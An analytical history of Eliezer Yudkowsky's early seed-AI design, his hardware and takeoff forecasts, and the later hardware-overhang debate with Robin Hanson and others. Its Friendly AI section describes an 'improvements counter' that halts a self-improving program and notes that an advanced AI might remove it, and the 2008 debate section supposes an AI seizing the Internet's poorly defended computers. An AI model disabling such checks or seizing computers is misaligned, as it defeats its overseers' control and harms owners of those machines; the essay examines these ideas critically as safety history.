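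Yudkowsky replied on 17 January that his range still extended to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late. His first reason was the seed AI's design. He had once imagined the whole human race networking its computers to build the AI, but had since "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a group of ordinary computers that work together on one problem.

Yudkowsky had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude", a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, because computer processors run much faster than neurons. He took neurons to run at about 200 hertz, or 200 steps a second, so the brain can complete only about 100 sequential steps in half a second. He reasoned that the brain makes up for this by using huge numbers of neurons at once to do in one step what a faster machine would do in a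 series of steps. He wrote that even a spreadsheet would need massive parallel power if it ran on a 200-hertz processor.

Yudkowsky had already contrasted gigahertz processors with 200-hertz neurons in "Singularity Analysis" to explain why a person who could rewrite his own brain would still lack some of an AI's advantages. He did not use the contrast there to argue that an AI would need less hardware.

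The argument works only if the brain's method takes more operations in total, not just more at once. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, whether one processor does them in turn or 500 processors share the work and finish in ten rounds. Parallel work wastes operations when, for example, neurons compute many possible answers and the brain uses only one. Some thinking may work this way, but much of vision applies the same operations to every part of an image, and a serial machine has to perform just as many. Yudkowsky gave no calculation showing why the saving should be a factor of 1,000 or 10,000, rather than 10 or a million.

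The cut in the hardware requirement is large enough to account for the new date without any improvement in the design. Dividing the requirement by 1,000 to 10,000 removes 10 to 13.3 doublings, or 15 to 20 years at 18 months per doubling. Subtracting that from 2025 gives a date between 2005 and 2010. Yudkowsky listed the design first and the other reasons "in no particular order", which suggests that he thought the design mattered most. But the obsolescence note on its own would wrongly suggest that his view of the hardware had stayed the same.

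If Yudkowsky started from the 10¹⁷ operations a second in his 1996 letter, his new estimate was 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's two figures for the brain. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) estimated that a single chip in March 2001 could perform about a billion operations a second. A network would have needed 10,000 such chips to reach even the lower figure. By 2008 it would have needed about 900 chips if speeds doubled every two years, or about 400 if they doubled every 18 months. A Beowulf network with human-equivalent power was therefore much more realistic in 2008 than in 2001, although he did not say that a seed AI had to start with that much power.

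Yudkowsky also told Fehlinger that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and that cognitive science and commercial AI had also moved faster, though by a smaller margin. Finally, he had stopped asking how ludicrous it was to imagine ever receiving Social Security and now asked when he had to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. Someone planning this way has reason to use an early date, because being late is the worse mistake. Part of the move to 2008 may therefore reflect a new use for the estimate rather than a new belief about the most likely year.

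### A mind made of specialised parts

Yudkowsky set out the new design in "General Intelligence and Seed AI". One of its opening sections, "Thinking About AI", discussed what he considered a classic mistake in the field. According to his summary in section 2.4 of *Creating Friendly AI*, researchers concentrated on skills that people regard as typically intelligent and neglected the underlying processes, which nobody notices because all humans have them. For example, people notice who plays chess well, but not that everyone can look at three balls and see that there are three.

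Yudkowsky used an example of this kind on 5 August 2001, when he explained to a mailing list how a team would assemble such a mind. The AI needs a symbol, or concept, for "three billiard balls". It must be able to recognise three balls, recall a typical example, and apply the concept to a mental image. One method is to compare the scene with a remembered group of three and check that each ball has exactly one partner in memory.

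This requires several kinds of parts to work together. Sensory modalities handle perception and mental imagery, and symbols describe what is in the imagery. A thought combines symbols into a structure, as a sentence combines words, and changes the imagery. Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts in which the imagery left by one thought triggers the next.

The programmers first had to get the parts to work separately, then make them produce a single thought. Yudkowsky called this thought "choreographed" because the team would choose it in advance, set up all the machinery for it and correct errors until it worked. The machinery had to be general, with no code written just to make the demonstration succeed.

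The AI would then take over some of this work. For concepts, the programmers would write the symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, then more complicated ones, such as three sets of four balls, and eventually "number". They would then delete the symbol for "three billiard balls" and place the AI in a simulated world where that concept was obvious and useful, to see whether the AI could form it again. Later tests would require the AI to form "three" in general and finally "number", which Yudkowsky expected to be extremely difficult.

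Thoughts would develop in a similar way. The programmers would start with fixed structures, then leave gaps that the AI could fill with different symbols. Eventually the AI would combine symbols according to general rules, about as freely as grammar allows words to be combined in a sentence. Yudkowsky expected the AI to have real sequences of thought before it had this freedom, because an AI can deliberate with a small stock of prepared structures.

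These milestones make the theory more testable than the *Plan*, but the deletion test is weaker than it looks, because the programmers have already built and adjusted the machinery to represent "three billiard balls" before they delete that concept. An AI that formed a useful concept nobody had written for it would be better evidence.

The AI's performance would also be hard to judge from outside. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would need real sequences of thought and several kinds of hand-written symbol before a team could teach it tic-tac-toe. A beginner can write an ordinary program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, so the achievement would be how the AI learned the game, and an observer would have to examine the AI's program to see that.

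The scheme changed little in the following year. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described intelligence as a system of specialised, interdependent processes and gave five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The August message already contains all five, with "symbols" in place of concepts and small pieces of Flare as the code.

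In section 2.4 of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky distinguished a mind's architecture from its content. Human genes hold a limited amount of information for wiring the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, but the hippocampus stores a lifetime of memories. Architecture is limited in the same way and is often a matter of design, while content has no fixed limit.

This distinction may explain why he thought a private team could replace an industry. In the *Plan*, companies would write modules for thousands of subjects. If an AI can acquire most of its content by learning, the programmers have to write only the architecture and enough content for learning to begin. How much work this saves depends on how much content the AI needs at the start, and Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that it needs a great deal.

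### Three stages of a seed AI's growth

In the same August message, Yudkowsky divided the growth of a seed AI into three overlapping stages.

| Stage | How the AI changes itself | What the programmers do |
|---|---|---|
| I. Reaching general intelligence | Heuristics improve other heuristics, as in Eurisko, without any understanding of the whole | Build the machinery and write the first symbols and thoughts |
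| II. Intelligent self-modification | It learns to understand its own design and rewrites itself from Flare into machine code | Fill out its general intelligence |
| III. From here to the Singularity | It brings its skills, especially in design, up to human level, gains more computing power, or both | Mostly teach, and write less code |

As the AI's thoughts became more capable, they would replace pieces of the programmers' Flare code. The turning point would be the move into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out directly, because the AI would then be running on code it had created. Yudkowsky expected stage III to pass more quickly than the other stages, even if it took more human effort in total, because people would be giving high-level instruction instead of programming.

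Additional hardware appears only in stage III, where it can substitute for some improvement in skill. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the computing power that stages I and II would need.

In this message he defined a hard takeoff as a rise in which the AI needs no significant further help from people and does not stop until it is well beyond human intelligence. The definition sets no time limit, so an AI that took ten years to rise this way would meet it, though that would usually be called a soft takeoff. Whether a rise qualifies also depends on what happens later, so nobody watching the start of a rapid rise could be certain that it was a hard takeoff.

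Yudkowsky thought a takeoff would probably begin after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before it matched people in overall ability. He was less sure which parts of the design a takeoff required. He claimed to know how to do many things that "should be *sufficient*" for a hard takeoff, but did not know whether they were necessary. Because AIs have advantages that people lack, an AI might take off without some process that humans need.

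In 1998, Yudkowsky had guessed that the last obstacle was an AI's understanding of its own architecture. His emphasis later shifted to general intelligence, and the main design problem became how to make a mind that could think about anything, including its own code. By February 2002, he estimated that general intelligence would take 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI, self-improvement 10 per cent, and ensuring that the AI was benevolent the remaining 10.

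### Hardware as a substitute for skill

Computing power still played a large part in *Creating Friendly AI*. In section 6.1.2, Yudkowsky contrasted his view with the usual account, in which hardware determines when AI arrives. He had followed that account in his 1996 letter. He now pictured the intelligence researchers need to create AI as a slowly falling line. The line falls because more computing power makes the problem easier, and AI appears when the line reaches the level of the most capable project.

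Yudkowsky wrote that "Nobody knows" how much computing power an AI needs, and that it probably depended on how smart the researchers were. He said that anyone who could build an AI that ran on a Pentium III, a common desktop processor at the time, was "vastly smarter than I am".

In this account, the date depends on the ability of the best researchers and on how much additional computing power eases the problem. If a tenfold increase makes the problem only slightly easier, one brilliant team could be decades ahead of everyone else. If it makes the problem much easier, an ordinary team could catch up within a few years by buying faster machines. Yudkowsky gave no measurement of this effect, so his account cannot produce a date the way Moravec's calculation could.

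The hardware trend still sets a rough limit on how long AI can take to arrive. Yudkowsky thought that with enough computing power, any good hacker might be able to create an AI. If one computer had a thousand times the power of the brain, or a global network had a million times as much, people might even create AI by accident. In section 6.2.2 he used this to argue against trying to ban AI. As long as Moore's Law continued, AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then smaller groups, then a lone hacker.

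In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough for a mind. But in section 6.1.3 he allowed that directed evolution, in which a computer generates many versions of a program and keeps the best ones, could equal or surpass intelligent design if there was a large enough surplus of hardware. He did not explain why a thousand times the brain's power should be enough for this or for accidental creation. Natural evolution tested enormous numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years, so a search on such a machine would have to be far more efficient.

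Yudkowsky also expected hardware to affect what happened after the first AI was built. In section 5.8.0.4 he wrote that the point at which a hard takeoff becomes possible depends purely on the system's computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting its code. He thought that the longer people took to develop AI, the more computing power they would have when they succeeded, so the AI could take off at a lower level of intelligence and the takeoff would be faster.

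The reconstruction of his 1998 model gives the same result. If development takes ten years longer and computing speed doubles every two years, power P is 32 times as large. A slope 1/32 as steep is then enough for the product of power and slope to reach 1, so an AI that is much worse at turning intelligence into better code could still take off. Yudkowsky was describing a hardware overhang, although he did not use the phrase. He also kept his 1998 argument that a clumsily written first AI would have more room to improve once it took off.

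In a footnote to section 6.1.1 he went further, writing that an AI of roughly human ability with a nanocomputer would amount to a superintelligence. Once somebody had the program, hardware alone could take it far beyond human ability. This assumes that more computing power would give such a program better ideas as well as faster thinking, which Max More had doubted in 1998.

Processor speed was another reason to expect a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky warned that a machine making full use of 2-gigahertz transistors might go "a very, very long way in an hour". In that hour, its processor performs as many successive steps as a 200-hertz neuron does in about 1,140 years. But a processor step is not a thought, and the comparison does not show how many steps an AI would need to find a useful improvement.

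### Preparing for the fastest takeoff

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He could not prove how fast a takeoff would be, so in section 2.2 he asked which assumption was safer for a designer. A cautious forecaster might assume that AI will take months or years to pass human intelligence, but he argued that a cautious designer of Friendly AI should assume weeks or hours, with no chance to correct a serious mistake. He compared this to planning a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes that half the expected number of drivers will use it, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in heavy trucks.

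Yudkowsky argued that the stakes made even an unlikely fast takeoff worth preparing for. He compared an AI that controls traffic, and so affects a few million people, with one that has advanced nanotechnology and affects billions. If the number of people affected is multiplied by the probability, a 0.1 per cent chance of the powerful AI carries as much weight as the certainty of the traffic controller. He did not claim that people should always follow this arithmetic, but he thought designers should consider both the stakes and the probabilities.

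In section 2.3 he also called an "ultrarapid takeoff" the most likely scenario, and referred readers to "General Intelligence and Seed AI" for the reasons. This forecast is weaker than the argument from caution, because nobody had a seed AI whose rate of improvement could support it. A reader who expects a slow takeoff can still accept the argument from caution if the preparations require few resources.

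Yudkowsky predicted in section 6.1.3 that even a project racing for the Singularity would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. In the August message, he advised designers to assume that a hard takeoff could begin in stage I or II. He wanted them to complete the structure of Friendliness before the AI either moved into machine code or became significantly creative in thinking about itself. Ideally, he wrote, they would finish it much sooner, before the structure of general intelligence was complete.

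One simple preparation, which Yudkowsky proposed in section 5.8.0.4 of *Creating Friendly AI*, was an "improvements counter" for any program that repeatedly improves itself. Suppose a program like Eurisko normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, such as creating a heuristic or finding a better setting. The counter checks the total after each improvement. If the program makes 50,000 without a programmer's approval, it stops trying to improve itself and alerts the team. If the total still reaches 51,000, the counter saves the program's state and shuts it down.

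At the normal rate, the programmers could take two weeks off and return to only 14,000 unapproved changes. The program would have to average more than about 3,500 a day to trigger the pause while they were away. Yudkowsky expected almost every alert to be a false alarm as far as the Singularity was concerned, but thought programmers would want to watch any sudden improvement.

He recognised that the counter would miss a takeoff consisting of a few very important changes. A more advanced AI might also notice the device and remove it, perhaps thinking it was a mistake in the code. Beyond a certain point, the AI would have to accept the reason for slowing down as part of its own goals. He called the resulting delay, in which the programmers catch up on Friendliness, a "controlled ascent".

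Yudkowsky also wanted the design to allow for changes of hardware. He expected people to develop the first AI on a computer with several matching processors, but wanted its Friendliness to survive if the AI moved itself to unreliable or mismatched ones. He had dropped the Internet as the place for the project's final run, but his list of cautious assumptions still included that an AI might use untrusted computers spread across it.

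Some of these proposals depend more than others on his theory of intelligence. Almost any self-improving program could have a counter. The more elaborate safeguards assume that programmers can inspect the AI's goals and that the AI can understand their explanations of why it might be mistaken. *Creating Friendly AI* takes its account of the mind from "General Intelligence and Seed AI", so much of the early safety work might not apply to AI built in some other way.

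Yudkowsky concluded in section 6.1.5 that it would be best to create Friendly AI shortly after AI first became computationally feasible. He argued that faster computers make an AI easier to build but do not make it easier to work out how to make one Friendly. Each year of delay would therefore let less capable researchers build AI without solving the problem of Friendliness. If computing power became abundant enough, careless projects would also have an advantage in speed. He thought humanity might survive ten competing first-rank projects but not a hundred.

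His argument leaves out that a theory of Friendliness may improve because people have had longer to work on it, even if faster computers don't help. Yudkowsky expected to improve his own theory "with time and experience". Delay helps only if researchers reduce the number of unsolved problems in Friendliness faster than better computers reduce the skill needed to build an AI, and he did not estimate either rate.

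### What became of the design

Yudkowsky and the Institute intended to build the AI they described. According to Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI to exceed human intelligence.

Nobody built the seed AI that the documents described. In August 2001, Yudkowsky still listed the first milestones as future work and noted that quite a few things had to happen before even those. The theory drew on neuroscience, cognitive psychology and evolutionary theory, but no working program showed that its parts would together produce general intelligence.

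Yudkowsky's public claims for his theory became more modest. In May 2000, he announced "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a" with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." Two years later, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'* described the new paper as "the Singularity Institute's shot at the problem". The paper, *Levels of organization in general intelligence*, eventually appeared in a book with the same five levels (Yudkowsky, 2007).

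Yudkowsky's forecast failed more clearly than his design did. He had said in January 2001 that he knew how to build a seed AI, but both 2008 and the end of his range in 2020 passed without one. His own figures make a lack of computing power an unlikely explanation. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions IBM's plan for a machine in 2005 that would perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at least ten times his reduced estimate for the brain if he started from 10¹⁷. IBM and others had computers of that speed well before 2020. Either his reduced estimate was far too low, or nobody had written the right program. If the program was the problem, the failure supports his general view that design is the obstacle but counts against his claim to have found the right design.

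The Institute also gave up the attempt, so the missed date does not show what a longer effort would have achieved. An editor later marked LessWrong's entry on seed AI as needing an update because it "still talks about SingInst trying to build a Seed AI". The programming language Flare, which Yudkowsky still considered necessary in August 2001, never came into general use.

Yudkowsky later called everything he had dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes all the design documents and apparently "Levels", which he wrote in 2002. Others continued to use the account of self-improvement in "Levels". LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper*, an outline for a planned article, lists the part of "Levels" on seed AI among its sources. The outline also includes a planned comparison between the effects of more hardware, including minds that people could copy and run quickly, and those of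 qualitative improvements in the minds themselves.

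## Could the right program take off on existing hardware?

If AI mainly lacks the right program, whoever finds that program may not have to wait for better computers. AI could then take off on machines that already exist. Yudkowsky never set out the argument for this in one place, but it needs four premises, and each of them appears somewhere in what he wrote between 1998 and 2001:

1. A better design needs less hardware to reach the same ability.
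2. The hardware now available exceeds what a humanly reachable design needs.
3. A program at that level can improve itself, and each improvement makes further ones possible.
4. Each round of improvement is quick, because nobody needs a factory to change software.

If the program's improvements to itself don't help it make further improvements, it runs on existing machines but stays near the level where its programmers left it. If the rounds of self-improvement are slow, manufacturers have time to build better computers, and the takeoff happens on those instead.

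### Where the premises appear

In a list message of 17 September 1998, Yudkowsky gave eight assumptions, some but not all of which he wrote are usually required by arguments for a Singularity. One was that people can write software that exceeds human intelligence with less computing power, "at least in the domain of computer design or efficient software". This is a modest form of the premise about design, since the AI has to beat people only at the skills needed for self-improvement. The eight assumptions also include the older route, in which engineers first match the brain's processing power and then somebody writes the AI.

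More hardware can also make up for knowing less about how to design an AI. In August 2001 Yudkowsky imagined a Moon made of "computronium", a hypothetical material that does nothing but compute. It would have quintillions of times the power of a brain, enough for an evolutionary search in which every individual had the power of millions of brains. He doubted that he or Eugene Leitl would need even a week to make it intelligent. He thought creating AI "without knowing what you're doing" would probably take substantially more hardware than a human mind contains.

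Yudkowsky himself treated the premise that self-improvement feeds itself as an assumption. In "Singularity Analysis" he wrote that the "basic hypothesis of seed AI" postulates a Transcend Point. He included the same idea in his September 1998 list, but there either better code or rapid infrastructure could sustain the improvement. Only better code would let an AI take off on the machines it already has.

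Yudkowsky was most definite about speed in the message of August 2001, where he wrote that a human-equivalent AI would probably shoot upwards within a couple of weeks. He expected it to do this by improving its software and absorbing additional hardware. An AI would not need a factory if it bought or took over existing computers. But in September 1998 he had allowed that a seed AI might run slowly enough for people to watch its sudden rise in slow motion.

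His statements about existing hardware varied much more.

| Date | Hardware | Yudkowsky's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | 10¹³ operations a second | Enough for a well-designed AI to reach nanotechnology |
| February 1999 | A large part of the Internet, working as one computer | Enough already |
| February 1999 | A Beowulf cluster | Enough in 2010 |
| February 1999 | One supercomputer | Enough in 2020 at the earliest |
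| January 2000 | The best machine a project could rent | Might or might not be enough |
| May 2001 | The whole Internet | Enough already for intelligence above the human level |
| August 2001 | What any profitable company could buy | Enough to start development, but not for human equivalence |

The figure of 10¹³ operations a second is hard to reconcile with the date of 2020. If the trend in his 1996 letter continued, the largest computers of early 2020 would perform more than 4,000 times as many operations a second. Program quality may explain part of the gap, because the 10¹³ figure was for code optimised as well as people could manage.

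Yudkowsky gave the February 1999 estimates in reply to Jeff Davis, a member of the Extropians list, who had asked whether anyone could build a self-enhancing AI with the hardware of the day. Yudkowsky said that, taken literally, the answer was yes. He bet that with control of all the hardware on the planet and enough time to write the software, he could run an AI that would improve itself enough to invent new hardware "before it ran out of room".

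Yudkowsky wanted software that would let the Internet work as a single parallel processor, a "super-Beowulf". Nobody had written that software, though he thought it would take far less effort than writing the AI. The early AI would also have to be better than people at writing programs for scattered machines. Given a super-Beowulf, he wrote, "we could do it right now, if we had the software".

In May 2001 another member, Spike Jones, asked whether a seed AI created that year would lack the computers for a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that the Internet already had enough computing power for "transhumanity". He then hedged, writing that the machines would probably either be enough for a hard takeoff or leave the AI unable to affect society significantly.

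If "existing hardware" means much of the Internet, Yudkowsky therefore stated the conclusion outright, in mailing-list messages and with conditions. His long documents leave it open. *Creating Friendly AI* recommends safeguards that would give an AI some chance of handling a takeoff safely "even if it starts tomorrow", which treats an immediate takeoff as possible without calling it likely. Readers who credit him with the claim that the right program would take off on an ordinary desktop computer are inferring it, and the four-step argument is a reconstruction.

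"Singularity Analysis" supports the conclusion less than it seems to. The efficient AI that might have run on the Internet of 1998 had no spare computing power, and Yudkowsky thought it might remain at the human level for years. The clumsy AI would have had plenty to spare, but it might need a tenth of the Internet as it would be twenty years later, when it would be much larger.

### Accumulated capacity and freed capacity

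An AI needs spare computing power to take off on existing machines, and that power can come from two sources. Computers may have kept improving before anyone had the right program, so spare capacity built up. Or the first working program may be inefficient and free up capacity as it rewrites itself.

Suppose computers become powerful enough for AI in 2005 but nobody finds the program until 2020. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, it doubles ten times in those fifteen years, so the computers of 2020 have about 1,000 times the required power (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

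The size of the surplus depends on which computers the AI can use. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that the power of a single chip doubled every couple of years, and suggested that the combined power of all the computers on the Internet doubled every nine months or less.

| Computers available to the AI | Doubling time | Doublings, 2005 to 2020 | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 24 months | 7.5 | About 180 times |
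| Computers that follow the 18-month trend | 18 months | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| The whole Internet | 9 months | 20 | About 1 million times |

The size of this surplus depends on how much a project spends. If an adequate machine cost $20 million in 2005 and prices followed the 18-month trend, the same power would cost about $20,000 in 2020. A project that spent $20 million that year would have a thousandfold surplus, while one that spent $20,000 could only just run the program. Yudkowsky also expected parallel machines to improve faster than single processors, so much of the surplus would consist of extra processors, which are better for running copies or searching many possibilities than for speeding up a single line of thought.

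If somebody finishes the program before adequate hardware exists, there is no surplus computing power. A program finished in 2005 that needs the machines of 2020 would run at about a thousandth of its intended speed, so a day's thinking would take nearly three years. Unless somebody makes the program more efficient, progress depends on how fast hardware improves, as in Moravec's account.

In "Singularity Analysis" Yudkowsky illustrated freed capacity with the clumsy AI that starts with a hundred times the brain's power. He contrasted his question, how much raw power it takes to create a seed AI, with "the usual skepticism". The usual sceptics accept that Moore's Law will supply all the power anyone could want, but doubt that people know what to do with it. If they are right for many years, unused capacity accumulates. Yudkowsky relied on this possibility when he argued in *Creating Friendly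 AI* that delay would make takeoff faster.

Accumulated capacity is available as soon as the program works, even if the program cannot improve itself, because its owners can run more copies. Freed capacity appears only after someone has made the program more efficient. If the AI has to do that work, it must already be good at rewriting its own code.

Multiplying the two figures can count the same capacity twice. In the example, suppose the 1,000-fold surplus is relative to what an efficient program needs, but the first program needs 100 times as much. That program could not have run before 2015, and in 2020 its machine has only about ten times the power it needs. If it then becomes as efficient as the better program, its surplus rises from ten to 1,000. The total is not 100,000, because the AI has only recovered the capacity that its inefficient design was using up.

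### Too little hardware for any reachable design

The argument fails if every design that people could find needs more computing power than exists. In February 1999, Billy Brown, also a member of the Extropians list, gave Davis an estimate of the hardware needed to match a brain. He started from the CAM-Brain Machine, a computer that simulated 37 million simplified neurons at roughly human speed. He thought engineers could link many such machines through a specialised network and reach 10¹² simplified neurons for several billion dollars. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, but Brown assumed that each does much more than a simplified one, so he rated the system as roughly equal to one brain.

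Davis had asked for a machine with a thousand times as many synapses as a brain, firing a thousand times as fast. Such a machine would have the power of a million brains and, at Brown's prices, would cost several thousand trillion dollars. Brown concluded that hardware for superintelligence was well out of reach, at least for machines built from simulated neurons.

Yudkowsky answered this well in a message to Davis later that day. Existing machines only have to run the AI until it can design better hardware, so they don't need enough power for a superintelligence. A program that works differently from the brain might also need less computing power than a count of neurons suggests. But nobody had such a program, so Yudkowsky could not show that existing hardware met its minimum requirements.

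Yudkowsky also argued that an AI on inadequate hardware would still be useful. In April 2000 Brown asked what good a human-level AI would be if it ran a million times slower than a person. "A great deal of good", Yudkowsky replied, because it could still rewrite its own code, however slowly, and use conscious thought sparingly alongside faster automatic processes. Its programmers would also know they had solved the problem of intelligence. They could run it on next year's machines, persuade IBM or another funder to buy more of the current ones, or give a copy to Eric Drexler to run on the first nanocomputer.

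Most of these suggestions help only when more hardware arrives. At a millionth of human speed, the AI would do about 32 seconds of human thinking in a year, which would give it little to show IBM and very little time to redesign itself. If speeds double every 18 months, next year's machines are only 1.6 times faster, and human speed is 30 years away. The automatic processes are the most promising part of the reply, because ordinary programs can do some work very quickly without anything like human thought.

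In "Singularity Analysis" he had also suggested that a stalled AI could trade speed for power. By running at a tenth of the speed, it could search more widely and deeply, as if it had ten times the computing power. He doubted that this would be enough if the AI had stalled for deep architectural reasons.

In May 2001, Hal Finney raised the problem that an AI might need the Internet's computers to become superhuman, but be unable to use such a badly connected system until it was already superhuman. He noted Yudkowsky's answer that the AI needed exceptional ability only in software design. Yudkowsky then conceded that an AI might be too dumb to use the Internet, in which case there would be no Singularity "until you can buy a sufficiently large supercomputer".

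He thought this unlikely because software was probably the main constraint. If progress was smooth, he expected the AI to become good enough to take off on the Internet first. A month or two later it could take off on the fastest supercomputer, and a month or two after that on whatever machine its programmers had used to develop it.

This timetable requires software to improve extremely fast. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky guessed that the Internet might have a billion computers. His example of a machine for developing an AI, which he said he had "pulled out of thin air", had 32 processors, so the Internet would have about 30 million times as many. In the reconstruction of his 1998 model, an AI can take off on the smaller machine only if its skill at turning intelligence into better code rises by roughly the same factor, and he allowed two to four months for this. Even if poor connections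 wasted 99.9 per cent of the Internet's power, the factor would still be about 30,000. His reason for not worrying about hardware therefore assumes much of what his argument needs to show about the speed of software improvement.

### Improvements that run out

Hanson had objected in 1998 that diminishing returns would stop a takeoff even on adequate hardware. Yudkowsky replied that progress in intelligence consists of "breakthroughs and bottlenecks". He described the history of AI as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". The wins included Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, Eurisko, the speech-understanding program Hearsay II, and Copycat, a program that solved analogies between strings of letters. He made an exception for fields such as speech recognition, where the principles were right and progress was slow because researchers lacked computing power.

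Hanson answered that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good at programming AI as anyone else. Since this was far from true, he concluded that many small insights must matter, and that people need years of reading and experience to collect them.

Hanson's test shows what a competent programmer needs better than it shows how a field advances, because a field can depend on a few great discoveries that take years to learn to use. But a seed AI has to be a competent programmer as well as a discoverer. If competence requires thousands of small lessons, the AI must learn them or get them from its programmers, and understanding its own architecture will not be enough.

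Yudkowsky also weakened the case for existing hardware by conceding to Hanson that he expected "a long period while we add more computers and fiddle continuously with the code" before the breakthrough. If that period lasted five years and computing power doubled every 18 months, computers would be ten times as powerful by the end of it. The takeoff might then happen on machines that did not exist when the program first ran.

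A hardware surplus can delay the effect of diminishing returns. Suppose that, in the reconstruction, the slope of efficiency halves after every round of improvement. Ten halvings reduce it to about a thousandth of its starting value, so a thousandfold surplus gives the AI ten more rounds before its gains start to shrink. If the good ideas run out completely, extra computing power does not help. Yudkowsky had no measurement of how quickly returns diminish. The question remains central to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which examines whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one.

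### Experiments that need large machines

A program may need little computing power to run but a great deal to discover. If researchers have to try 100 designs at full size before they find one that works, and each trial takes a week on an adequate machine, the search takes about two years. On a machine a thousand times slower, the same search would take about 1,900 years, even if the finished program is efficient enough to run on it.

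Yudkowsky raised this problem, without offering a solution, in a short message in December 1999, when the list was discussing Blue Gene, the supercomputer IBM planned to build. He thought any half-decent seed AI could adapt its software to the machine. The real problem, in his view, would come if the programmers needed such hardware to get the AI to the stage of rewriting its low-level code, or, worse, "if we can't develop the seed architecture without the hardware".

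In October 2000, Eugene Leitl described AI as having two linked bottlenecks: getting fast enough hardware and programming it to act intelligently. He proposed using the available hardware to search for the program. On this view, better computers help researchers find the program as well as run it, so when they find it depends partly on how quickly hardware improves.

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky expected an AI industry to devote far more computing power than the project had to generating improvements that everyone could share. Thousands of customers would in effect run experiments that the project could not run itself. The private team he later preferred would have to do without those computers or find others.

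In August 2001 Yudkowsky claimed that any profitable business could already buy enough hardware to start developing an AI "if they knew what they were doing", and that this had probably been true since 1995. But researchers may need large experiments to learn what they are doing, so meeting that condition could itself require more hardware.

Once a seed AI is improving itself, its need for experiments also casts doubt on the premise that each round is quick. Suppose the AI must run a complete new version of itself for a day to learn whether a change has helped. It can then complete at most 365 successive rounds a year, however quickly it thinks of changes. With a thousandfold surplus of computing power, it could test 1,000 changes at once, but each round would still take a day, and the tests would use more computing power as the AI grew. Yudkowsky's 1998 proposal to test one module at a time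 on small problems avoids these full runs only for changes whose benefits show up in a single module. He gave no method for testing a change that affects the whole mind with little time or computing power.

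## Hardware overhang as an explicit argument, 2002 to 2021

Yudkowsky's early writing contains the parts of the hardware overhang argument, but he had no name for it and mixed it with his own design for a seed AI. After 2008, other researchers separated the argument from that design. They asked what would happen if AI of any design arrived late, on computers that had been improving for years without it.

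### Engelbart's team and the thousand small insights

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their dispute in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid improvement of its own abilities.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve one another in private until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what could convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Sets of tools do sometimes improve together in a loop, but Hanson thought these bursts of improvement usually ran out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

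The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could give a team tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text like that later used on the web. Few small teams have been so far ahead with the right ideas. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate as a large community builds and uses the tools.

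Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. He stressed "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse helped Engelbart's programmers edit text, but they still had to think of the next tool at the usual speed. An AI that improved its own thinking would speed up that step too. Hanson replied that he did not see why early success should help an AI win again more than it would help a human team with good tools.

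Hanson also listed factors that put the winner of a technical race far ahead of everyone else. One was "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices. A rival that lacks 20 of 1,000 equally valuable insights is 2 per cent behind, while a rival that lacks one of five is 20 per cent behind. Leaked information and shared standards narrow the gap, and Hanson thought they had made the farming and industrial revolutions much less one-sided than the early history of life. Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors, but he and Hanson still disagreed about how lumpy AI was, because Yudkowsky had held since 1998 that the field advanced through a few big wins.

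Spare hardware entered the debate as something the first AI could seize. Yudkowsky observed that many projects can use the same good design unless patents prevent it, but an AI that takes over the Internet's poorly defended computers may be able to keep other AIs off them. A small lead in design could then become a large lead in computing power, and a rival who copied the design would have fewer machines to run it on. This weakens Hanson's point about leaks but not his point about small insights. An AI could set millions of copies to look for small insights, but copies with the same design and experience may keep finding the same ones.

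### When the program comes last

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, who had contributed to the 2008 debate, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, set out the overhang argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They started from a forecast that they attributed to Moravec, Vinge and the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, among others. It held that cheap computers would be more powerful than the brain within several decades, and that somebody would probably write human-level software within two decades after that. On this forecast, human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

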